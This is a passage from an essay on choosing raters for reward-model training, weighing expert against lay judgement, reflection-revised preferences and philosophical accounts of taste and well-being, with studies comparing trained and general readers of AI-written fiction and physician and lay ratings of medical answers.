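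The argument for expert raters is stronger for correctness that someone can check than for taste. A patient who chooses the answer with the wrong dose has missed the mistake, and would change their choice if someone pointed it out. The expert's label therefore serves the patient's own aim, and people who want reward models to learn from users have little reason to object. But a reader who learns that novelists find a story badly paced may still enjoy it without making a mistake. Literary training may improve taste or only change it. Hume himself accepts that some differences in taste are blameless. In his example, a reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show that any of these preferences is wrong.

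Programs can check many answers in mathematics, so expert labels are most useful for questions that have a right answer but that no program can check. One example is whether a piece of advice is safe for a patient who takes four other medicines.

Much of what people value in expert work can't be reduced to checks of this kind. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgements that people had already made on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. The judgements included which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project's maintainers adopted and which stories readers voted for. The researchers then tried to predict them in three ways:

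- with programs that check or count features of the text;
- with these programs plus written criteria, which a language model applied;
- with a model trained directly on the texts and the judgements.

The third method beat the second in every field. The written criteria missed 8% to 26% of the predictable preference in mathematics, depending on the task, and 8% to 28% in software engineering. The gaps were largest in creative writing and peer review. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the missing part is tacit knowledge, which people share but can't put into words. But they estimated how much the results could have improved with criteria that nobody had yet found, and the gap remained.

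A cheaper way to use experts is to have them write down their criteria for lay raters or a language model to apply. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a preference model gave to written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it lost. That favours having experts make the choices themselves. But in the same research, community votes were the hardest judgements to put into words and the choices of editors and prize judges were the easiest, so written criteria may lose less of an expert's judgement than of a crowd's.

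### A doctor compares two answers

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chat model, "I forgot my tablet last night. Should I take two today?" One answer explains how long the drug stays in the blood and how a missed dose affects clotting tests, and concludes that the patient should not double the dose. The other tells the patient not to take two, to take the next tablet at the usual time, and to record the missed dose for the clinic.

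Both answers are correct. A doctor might well prefer to read the technical one, as Gârbacea would expect, but would probably want the patient to get the plain one. These preferences are consistent because they concern different readers.

| Instruction to the doctor | What the label records | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Which answer do you prefer?" | What the doctor likes to read | Technical |
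| "Which answer would you want this patient to get?" | What the doctor endorses for the patient | Plain |
| "Which answer would this patient choose?" | The doctor's guess about the patient's taste | Plain, though a friendlier answer with the wrong advice might beat it |

If a third answer told the patient to take two tablets, the doctor would reject it under either of the first two instructions. The wording of the instructions matters less for judging whether an answer is correct than for judging which of two correct answers is better.

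The wording of the instruction to raters can have a large effect on the reward model. Suppose that 70% of doctors would rather read the technical answer, but 90% would want the patient to get the plain one. A reward model trained on what doctors would rather read scores the technical answer 0.85 higher, while one trained on what they want for the patient scores the plain answer 2.20 higher. If the instruction says only "choose the better answer", and half the doctors interpret it each way, the plain answer gets 60% of the labels and scores 0.41 higher. Two doctors picked at random would then agree 52% of the time, compared with 82% if all of them chose the answer they want for the patient. A developer might conclude that the doctors disagree about medicine, when they were answering different questions.

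Coyne calls this problem fragmentation. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they could not know whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the community's. He suggests that instructions like these may partly explain why raters often disagree.

The endorsement question is usually the right one for expert labels, and Hume gives a reason. A speech aims to persuade a particular audience, so a critic from another country must imagine being in that audience before judging it. Hume adds that a work is better or worse according to how well it serves its purpose, which for history is to instruct. The purpose of the answer about warfarin is to keep a worried person safe until the next tablet. A doctor who marks it down for leaving out the pharmacology is judging it by a different purpose.

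The instruction also needs to describe the audience. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) has expert raters compare pairs of works against a brief, and takes the majority's choice as correct. It treats clicks and shares as data to test against the experts' judgement, because the two agree in some cases and differ sharply in others, such as posts designed to provoke anger. In the doctor's case, the brief would describe who is asking and what they need to do next. The technical answer might serve a specialist nurse better, even if the question were the same. The prompt must also show who is asking, or the reward model can't treat the two cases differently.

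### Finding the experts

Hume himself asked how anyone could tell true critics from pretenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, earlier commentators charged him with circularity, for defining good works as those that true critics approve and true critics as those who approve good works. Hume's reply is that people can investigate someone's practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice as matters of fact. More recent commentators, following Peter Kivy, answer that this leads to a regress, because deciding whether a critic's perception is fine enough, or whether the critic has made the right comparisons, takes another judgement of the same sort.

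Mill's test has a similar weakness. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, he says he believes that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have already lost the capacity for the higher. Anyone who tries both and settles on the lower therefore stops counting as a qualified judge, so it is hard to see what could count against Mill's view. A company that dismissed every expert who disagreed with its preferred experts would be doing much the same thing.

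One solution is to choose the test cases independently of the judges. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) describes how the philosopher Jerrold Levinson does this. For Levinson, masterpieces are works that have stood the test of time, ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, and those critics' responses show the value of other works. A developer could do the same in medicine by choosing doctors whose past diagnoses turned out to be right and asking them about cases whose answers aren't yet known.

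Testing raters on known cases works well when facts settle those cases quickly. The test of time is slower, and there are no classic chatbot answers to test raters on. Developers mostly rely on licences, degrees and publications, which show that a profession has accepted someone but not that its standards are good. These credentials also apply to a narrower range of questions than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for Hume, becoming a good judge of epic poetry does not make someone a good judge of architecture. A cardiologist's licence is likewise weak evidence that they can judge a skin complaint well. Even well-chosen experts may disagree.

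### Professional interests and fashions

A profession can also have interests that differ from those of the people it serves. MacIntyre distinguishes practices, such as medicine, from the institutions that sustain them, such as hospitals, which must acquire and distribute money, power and status. He argues that no practice lasts long without institutions, but that their competition for these goods always threatens to corrupt it. In his view, only the honesty, courage and fairness of its practitioners can protect it.

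Practitioners' own interests could affect their labels. Doctors may favour answers that send the patient to a doctor, and lawyers may favour answers that recommend hiring a lawyer, sincerely believing this is good advice. Professional writers have a more direct conflict of interest when they judge machine-written fiction, because it competes with their own. Hume requires a critic to set aside any interest as a friend, enemy, rival or commentator. Developers can help by hiding which texts a machine wrote, and by asking about accuracy separately from whether the user should see a professional. But developers have interests too. Coyne warns that a company can claim to defer to independent raters while controlling the process, so that the raters appear partly responsible for any harm.

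Professional standards also change, and judges may mistake the fashion of their day for a lasting standard. One of Hume's own judgments has dated, although he thought poetry safer from this than philosophy because Virgil had kept his reputation while one philosophical system replaced another. Hume wrote that only an absurd critic would call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, whom he considered the better writer, but many critics today would put Bunyan first.

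MacIntyre accepts that a practice's standards have a history and are open to criticism, but he argues that people must learn the best standards reached so far before they can improve on them. A reward model, however, learns the standards its raters held when they labelled the data, so a developer who wants it to follow later changes has to collect new labels.

Even a sound standard could make everyone's tastes the same. Levinson worried that ideal critics, who share preferences, would lose the individual tastes that partly make people who they are, but he answered that they could still choose differently among works of equal value. Riggle doubts that such choices amount to a distinctive taste. He also questions whether the worry counts against the ideal. People may have good reasons not to pursue an ideal even if it is the right one. A developer could likewise accept that novelists are the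 best judges of fiction and still decide not to give every user the novelists' taste.

### What novices can follow

The last objection concerns the endorsement question itself. Doctors can choose well for a patient only if they know what the patient will understand, and long training may make this harder to judge, for example by making them forget that "anticoagulant" is a difficult word. Mill's qualified judges have experienced both of the things they compare, but most doctors last read a medical answer as a layperson decades ago. Hume is more optimistic, and says that educated people can allow for the customs of a distant age in a way that a common audience cannot. But understanding an ancient play is a different skill from judging what a frightened patient will take in.

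One reply is to choose experts whose practice includes explaining things. A family doctor or a school science teacher gets daily evidence of what people misunderstand, while a laboratory researcher may get none. Another reply is to test answers on lay readers instead of asking experts to guess what those readers will understand. Once doctors have rejected the answers that are wrong or leave out something important, the developer could show the rest to lay readers and ask them what they would do next. If a reader of the warfarin answer says "take one tablet at the usual time", the answer has worked, even if the doctor disliked its style.

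Experts and lay readers could also work on the same label. Hume observed that many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves but can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. An expert could mark the strengths and mistakes in two answers and leave the choice to the reader. The label would then record the reader's own preference, informed by what the expert noticed.

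## The case for preferences revised on reflection

Several philosophers have based theories of what is good for people on what those people would choose if they knew what they had missed. On these theories, people can be wrong about what is good for them, but only by their own standards. This suggests a third source of labels for reward models, which is raters' revised choices. Raters could change their first choices, which are final when a developer trains on users' votes, and experts would inform raters without choosing for them.

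### What people would want if they knew more

The economist Harsanyi begins *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* with the principle of preference autonomy, which holds that only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately decide what is good for that person. He accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but thinks this can only mean that their current wants conflict with their own deeper preferences. He therefore distinguishes the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion, from their true preferences. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

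A later paper, Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which would do almost nothing for his type of the disease. Medicine A is the best treatment, and Ron would ask for it if he knew the medical facts, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also considers drug addiction, where facts alone don't settle the matter. If an addict concludes after careful thought that giving up would be better, that is the addict's informed preference, even if they then fail to give up. Harsanyi accepts the opposite conclusion too, if the addict reaches it carefully. He mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. On Harsanyi's view, Freud's judgement decides, even if a doctor might have chosen differently.

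Harsanyi doesn't count preferences that people profess because they seem sophisticated, sometimes for so long that they no longer know what they like. A rater who picks the more literary of two stories to look cultivated would be an example. He also excludes malice and envy from his measure of social good, even when people would still have them with full information. Reflection is therefore not his only filter, since a rater could think carefully and still prefer the answer that humiliates someone.

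The moral philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt would call a thing good if people would desire it after repeatedly and vividly picturing every fact that could affect the desire, drawing on the science of their day, public evidence and logic. Brandt called this reflection value-free because only facts should influence the desires, without pressure from praise, blame or anyone's prestige.

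Asking what a fully informed person would want can give odd results. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and so would not want to look. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge and faultless reasoning, and asks what this idealized version, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

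Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them.

All three theories are about what is good for the person who holds the preferences. They apply to users who rate answers to their own questions, but hired raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. A rater's careful preference about a stranger's medicine is not the stranger's informed preference. Railton's question can be adapted to partly solve this problem, by asking raters what answer they would want if they were in the user's position and knew what they know now.

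### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's account of reflection suits hired raters better because it starts from judgements about what is right, rather than from what a person wants for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's considered judgements are those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls leaves out judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the result. People then compare their judgements about particular cases with the principles they think govern those cases, and may revise either until the two agree. Rawls calls that state reflective equilibrium.

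Suppose a user has failed a professional exam three times, gives a chat model the three scores and asks whether to try again. One answer bluntly says that the scores have hardly moved and the user should consider other work. The other comforts the user by praising their persistence, mentioning that some people pass after several attempts and suggesting that they decide later. A rater chooses the comforting answer but also believes that advisers should answer the question they are asked, which this answer avoids. Under Rawls's method, the rater could either change the choice or qualify the principle to let advisers wait when somebody is distressed. This kind of revision differs from Ron's because the rater may have known every relevant fact from the start.

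### Four meanings of reflection

Writers use "reflection" for at least four different changes to a rater's situation, and each can affect the exam example differently.

| What changes | Exam example | What it may correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information | The rater learns that the user must accept or refuse a job by Friday | False or missing beliefs | Doesn't help a rater who already knows the facts |
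| More time | The rater rereads both answers the next morning and sees that the comforting one gives no advice | Haste and passing moods | Adds nothing that the rater couldn't have noticed before |
| Other people's arguments | Someone who once failed the same exam explains why blunt advice was useless on the day of the result | Considerations the rater missed | The rater may give in to eloquence or status |
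| Idealisation | An imagined version of the rater knows everything relevant and has felt what it is like to receive each answer | In theory, every mistake | Nobody can observe the choice |

Philosophers combine the conditions for reflection in different ways. Harsanyi's definition requires a person to be ideally well informed, careful in reasoning and calm. Brandt has people consider relevant information repeatedly and tries to exclude other people's influence. Rawls's method takes time, and in its wider form people also test their views against rival theories and the arguments for them.

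A developer who gives raters an extra five minutes therefore learns little about whether new facts would change their minds, and neither result shows what an ideal version of the rater would choose. Harsanyi himself calls informed preferences theoretical constructs, because nobody can observe them the way they can observe actual choices.

### Extrapolated volition and other targets for AI

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, took up the most ambitious version. He was asking what a superintelligent AI should aim at, long before chat models existed. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, which is really in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposes that the AI should work out what humanity would wish for under better conditions, and his description of those conditions covers all four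 meanings of reflection:

- People would know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They would think faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They would be closer to the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him.
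- They would have developed further together, because people's views change through contact with others and not "alone in a padded cell".

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could counter a weak and confused one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

Yudkowsky also suggests three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from results they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible.

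Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend should act only on wishes a short distance from the friend's current ones, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere for others' good. If the friend, Fred, says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", they should accept his answer. Yudkowsky wrote this rule for humans dealing with humans, which includes companies that collect labels.

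The philosopher Iason Gabriel made the choice of target explicit in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel distinguishes aligning an AI system with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. In the exam example these can come apart:

- The *instruction* is to say whether the user should try again.
- The *intention* behind it may be to get help with planning the next year.
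- The *revealed preference* is whichever answer the user rewards with a thumbs-up.
- The *informed preference* is the answer the user would want after learning the real chances of passing.
- The user's *interest* is whatever would be best for them, whether or not they would ever want it.
- *Values* concern what the system ought to do, including its effects on other people.

Ordinary preference labels are closest to revealed preferences, while a physician labelling medical answers usually aims at the patient's interest. The case for reflection is a case for informed preferences, which lie between the two. Gabriel looks beyond individual users and argues that people disagree too much about morality for designers to look for the one true theory. He argues that designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection.

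Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that Gabriel's definition of values, as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, is too vague to train a model on. They prefer the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for a place that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value. In their method for collecting such criteria, Moral Graph Elicitation, people judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation.

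*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), questions whether preferences are the right target for alignment. They argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values, that some values may not be comparable on one scale, and that the theory of rational choice doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. In the exam example, raters would ask what a good adviser owes someone who has just failed. MacIntyre would put a similar question to experienced advisers, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let everyone affected help answer it. Under either approach, people could work out the standard using Rawls's method of going back and forth between cases and principles.

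### Could an ideal rater choose between bluntness and comfort?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the appeal to fully informed preferences unworkable, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticizes it on related grounds. Both are concerned with whole lives, so their objections are easier to see if we replace the choice between the two exam answers with a choice between two kinds of life, one among people who always speak bluntly and one among people who always soften bad news.

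An ideal rater has to know what both options are like. Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone used to blunt answers, for example, may hear comforting ones as evasive. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts this with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, where trying one flavour doesn't change your tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, a rater would have to change so completely between them that they would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

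Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. According to a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, he replies that remembering a life alongside many others may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the adviser insane. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but not that one is impossible. In a reply to Sobel included in *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong outline of the debate, the philosopher Anton Tupa doubts that judging a life requires adopting its point of view.

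Even if an ideal rater could choose, the result might not express the real rater's preference. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts to hear one's faults listed, but a real person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by what that adviser wants. Suppose a rater values frankness and picks the blunt answer, while a far more empathetic, ideal version of that rater picks the comforting one. A developer who recorded the comforting answer would attribute to the rater a preference that the rater rejects. Zhuang (2025) raises a similar problem in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. David has no feeling for music, but a fully informed David might become a fan and want the real David to go to a festival. Zhuang doubts that this gives the real David a reason to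 go.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that this happens because the limitations the theory removes help shape what people can value. Murphy also mentions a related doubt about Rawls, whether the decisions of imaginary people can bind real ones. With labels the doubt is practical, because nobody made the ideal rater's choice and somebody at the company, or a model it trained, has to guess it.

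The remaining objection is that informed raters may form different preferences. One rater might read first about people who gave up a career after harsh advice and then about people who wasted years on false hope, while another reads the same accounts in reverse. What each reads first may make them suspicious of what they read next. Railton suggests that a person could reach full information through a series of small changes in belief, but only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he admits is a big "if". Sobel points out that a person's outlook also changes over a lifetime, so each person has many possible ideal versions, which may disagree.

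The LessWrong post proposes letting these versions form a parliament that votes and bargains. This may be good enough for an AI system that only needs an estimate of what someone values, but the outcome would depend on which versions were included. Railton is less troubled by disagreement, because on his view, if A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, then several things are equally good for A.

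For labelling, the order of the arguments is the most serious of these problems. A rater who compares two answers for ten minutes doesn't need to live two lives and won't change so much that they no longer recognise themselves, but the order in which they read the arguments could still decide the label.

### Why correct a rater at all?

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks what justifies improving people's preferences. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument with the example of a watch. People have good reason to charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if people's preferences make things good, there seems to be no reason to correct them. A reason to correct them would suggest that something else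 makes things good and preferences only track it. A supporter of expert raters could accept this argument and add that experts track what is good more accurately.

Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time and vary the order. There is no fact about which flavour is best apart from what the person likes, but some conditions are better than others because they let the person respond to what the ice cream is really like. Similarly, a rater may need to know that the user's decision is due on Friday, because the deadline affects whether the user can follow a suggestion to decide later. This is consistent with Sobel's 1994 criticism, because a person can need more information without needing all of it.

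### Reflection that raters can carry out

This suggests a more modest position, which drops the ideal rater and keeps the corrections that real raters can make. Murphy, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, thinks a theory that requires less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means knowing everything, and that Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which people are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Starting from Railton's view, Shemmer (2011) reaches a similar limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, where what a person's informed self can reasonably want for them depends on what information it could reliably convey to them.

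The modest claim is comparative. If raters learn something relevant, think about it and change their choice for a reason they can state, the second choice is usually better evidence of what they want than the first. This doesn't depend on where endless reflection would lead. A developer could put it into practice by adding three things to an ordinary labelling task:

1. *A reason.* After choosing, the rater writes a sentence or two explaining the choice. "It's kinder" and "the pass rate it gives is correct" call for different checks, and Coyne's scheme would send them to different people. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss part of what people prefer, so the reason should accompany the choice and not replace it.
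2. *A counter-argument.* The rater sees a short case for the other answer, with any important fact the first choice overlooked. Following Brandt, it should leave out who wrote it and avoid praise or blame.
3. *A chance to revise.* The rater keeps or changes the choice and says what made the difference. The developer stores both choices.

The counter-argument could also cover assumptions that neither answer states. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the decisions behind a set of possible answers and lets annotators change a decision and see which answer follows. In the exam example, one such decision might be whether to treat the user as asking for a forecast or for support.

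The way a developer presents the arguments can change the reward model even if nobody finds them convincing. Suppose that 65 of 100 raters first choose the comforting answer, and that a fifth of raters switch whenever they see a counter-argument, to be agreeable. The Bradley-Terry formula initially scores the comforting answer 0.62 above the alternative. If all 100 raters see a counter-argument, 13 leave the comforting answer and 7 move to it, so 59 choose it and its lead falls to 0.36. If only the 65 see one, 52 stay with the comforting answer and its lead falls to 0.08. All raters should therefore see a case against their own first choice. A comparison group should choose again without seeing any argument, since some people change their answers when a researcher repeats the question.

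Developers can also test whether the order of the facts affects raters' preferences. If half the raters see the facts about wasted years first and the other half see the facts about abandoned careers first, the two groups should prefer each response at similar rates. If they don't, the difference is what Yudkowsky calls spread, and the developer should record the pair as unsettled instead of adopting the result from the more common order. The extra work makes each label slower and more expensive, so it would make sense to save it for pairs on which first choices split, or for questions where a mistake could do harm.

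The hardest case is a rater who sees the counter-argument and keeps their choice. Yudkowsky's rule for friends would let the choice stand, which separates this position from expert correction. The rule is reasonable when a rater still prefers comfort to bluntness, but much less so when a rater has seen the evidence that a dose is wrong and still prefers the answer that recommends it. Harsanyi could reply that such a rater isn't reasoning carefully, so the choice doesn't show a true preference. But then someone other than the rater has to decide what counts as careful reasoning, and on medical questions that would probably be a physician.

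## How far lay and expert judgements differ

If lay and expert raters chose the same answers, developers could hire the cheaper group, and it would hardly matter in practice whose choices they used. A fair test gives both groups the same texts and the same question, and hides who wrote the texts. Few researchers have done all three. The most careful test concerns literary prose, where nobody can look up the right answer.

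### Trained and general readers of literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by language models with passages by 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. For each of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. They worked from twenty sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of the content, with no time limit and a fee of $75. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with a machine-written one on the same content.

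They also produced a second kind of machine text. For each of 30 living authors, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training) on the author's complete books, leaving out the passages that the contestants had to recreate. This gave another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers also judged passages, though never their own. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The judges did not know who or what had written each passage. They chose the better-written passage of a pair or, when the real author's text was shown beside the pair, the one closer to that author's style. They explained each choice in two or three sentences and made 10,920 choices in total.

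Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, here the odds that readers choose the AI passage divided by the odds that they choose the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI.

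These ratios make the differences in readers' choices look larger than they are. If readers pick the AI passage 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the human passage's odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the ratio is about 5.4. The table shows each ratio with the share of choices it implies.

| Question and type of AI text | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: AI's share | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI's share |
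|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Closer to the author, prompted AI | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Closer to the author, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the models had only a prompt, trained and general readers disagreed about whether the human or AI passages were better written. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned from the trained readers would score the human passage 1.02 higher, while one that learned from the general readers would score the AI passage 0.30 higher. Three trained and nineteen general readers judged each pair, so if a developer pooled their labels, the AI passage would get about 53% of them, despite the trained readers' clear preference for the human passage.

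After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's passages, and the gap between them on quality fell from about 31 percentage points to 12. The remaining gap is too large to be due to chance. But fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, so how much experts and lay readers disagree depends heavily on what they are reading.

Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed the features that make machine prose recognisable. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram rated as more machine-like, but general readers were not. The density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of this pattern among trained readers. The experiment can't show whether they disliked particular flaws or disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot's.

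The study has other limits. The trained readers came from similar American programmes and judged passages written by their peers, so they may have favoured the prose those programmes teach. The passages were short imitations, which don't test plot or structure. The models date from 2024, several generations ago, so the figures for prompted models may not hold for current ones.

The general readers' leaning toward AI writing has some outside support. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages.

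### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, studied the explanations. They used the same 28 trained readers and contest, with 131 lay judges, so their results do not independently confirm the earlier ones. They decided each pair by a majority vote of three trained or five lay judges. Against prompted models, the trained majority preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay majority did so in 44%.

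Majority voting makes the trained readers' preferences look stronger than they were individually. If each of three judges independently chooses the human passage 73.5% of the time, as the odds ratio of 0.13 implies, the majority will choose it about 83% of the time. After fine-tuning, 62% of majorities of trained readers and 69% of majorities of lay readers chose the AI passage. With only 90 pairs, that difference was not statistically significant.

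Lay judges tended to say that writing they liked "flows well" or was "easier to follow". They often mentioned emotional impact without explaining where it came from. Trained judges wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, and what an image or a sentence's rhythm contributed.

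In one pair of passages, a trained judge and a lay judge noticed the same feature but disagreed about whether it was good. One passage followed an internet-addicted character named Kant in a loose, slangy voice. The trained judge preferred it because the voice conveyed Kant's humour and self-deprecation. The lay judge had to reread it, found its conversational style hard to follow and preferred the plainer passage. The lay judge had already noticed the voice, so pointing it out would probably not have changed the choice.

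Another lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace was famous for very long sentences. The complaint is reasonable as a view of good prose, but it would be a mistake if the question were which passage sounded more like Wallace. A developer who asks only which passage is better can't tell from the label whether the judge disliked the style or misjudged the resemblance.

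Trained and lay judges sometimes agreed for different reasons. For example, a trained judge and a lay judge both preferred a passage that a fine-tuned model wrote in the style of the novelist Marilynne Robinson. The trained judge pointed to the rhythm of its repeated clauses, while the lay judge quoted a line about seeing a wild berry and called it "a beautiful image".

### Two types of reader

Other researchers have asked whether lay and expert readers respond to different qualities in general. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five existing datasets, in which 101 people had judged 1,471 stories and synopses. Readers' preference for AI text varied widely across four of them:

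| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | How often readers favoured AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | Twelve language models | 23% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

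The more literary training the readers had, the less they liked the AI's work. However, the human writing it was compared with also got stronger from one dataset to the next, and lay readers might have preferred *The New Yorker*'s stories too, so these percentages alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the readers.

Marco and colleagues also tried to describe each reader's taste. They measured 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, vocabulary variety and changes of emotion. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict from those features which of two texts the reader had ranked higher. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most to the predictions, without using the readers' backgrounds.

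The readers fell into two groups. One was mainly business students and the crowd workers from the fifth dataset, who cared most about sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and liked texts that combined elaborate sentences with easy words. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, who gave more weight to range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in feeling. They liked texts that were less uniformly cheerful and less predictable from one sentence to the next. Literature students were in both groups.

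The literature students' position is consistent with taste changing gradually with training. But the evidence is limited, because only 13 of the 101 readers were experts, and experts and lay readers judged different texts. A feature that hardly varies within a set of stories can't help predict how anyone ranks them, so the split into two groups may partly reflect the different texts.

Marco and colleagues also cite a finding that RLHF and similar methods lowered a measure of models' linguistic originality by about 30%. If critics value unpredictable prose more than crowd workers do, the choice of who labels the data could affect how much originality models lose in training, though none of these datasets tests that directly.

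### Physicians and lay readers on medical answers

Medical answers, unlike fiction, can be judged partly on matters of fact. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from a public forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated medical qualities such as accuracy, and the laypeople rated how useful, clear and trustworthy the answers seemed.

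| Quality | Raters | GPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Gives clear steps to take | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

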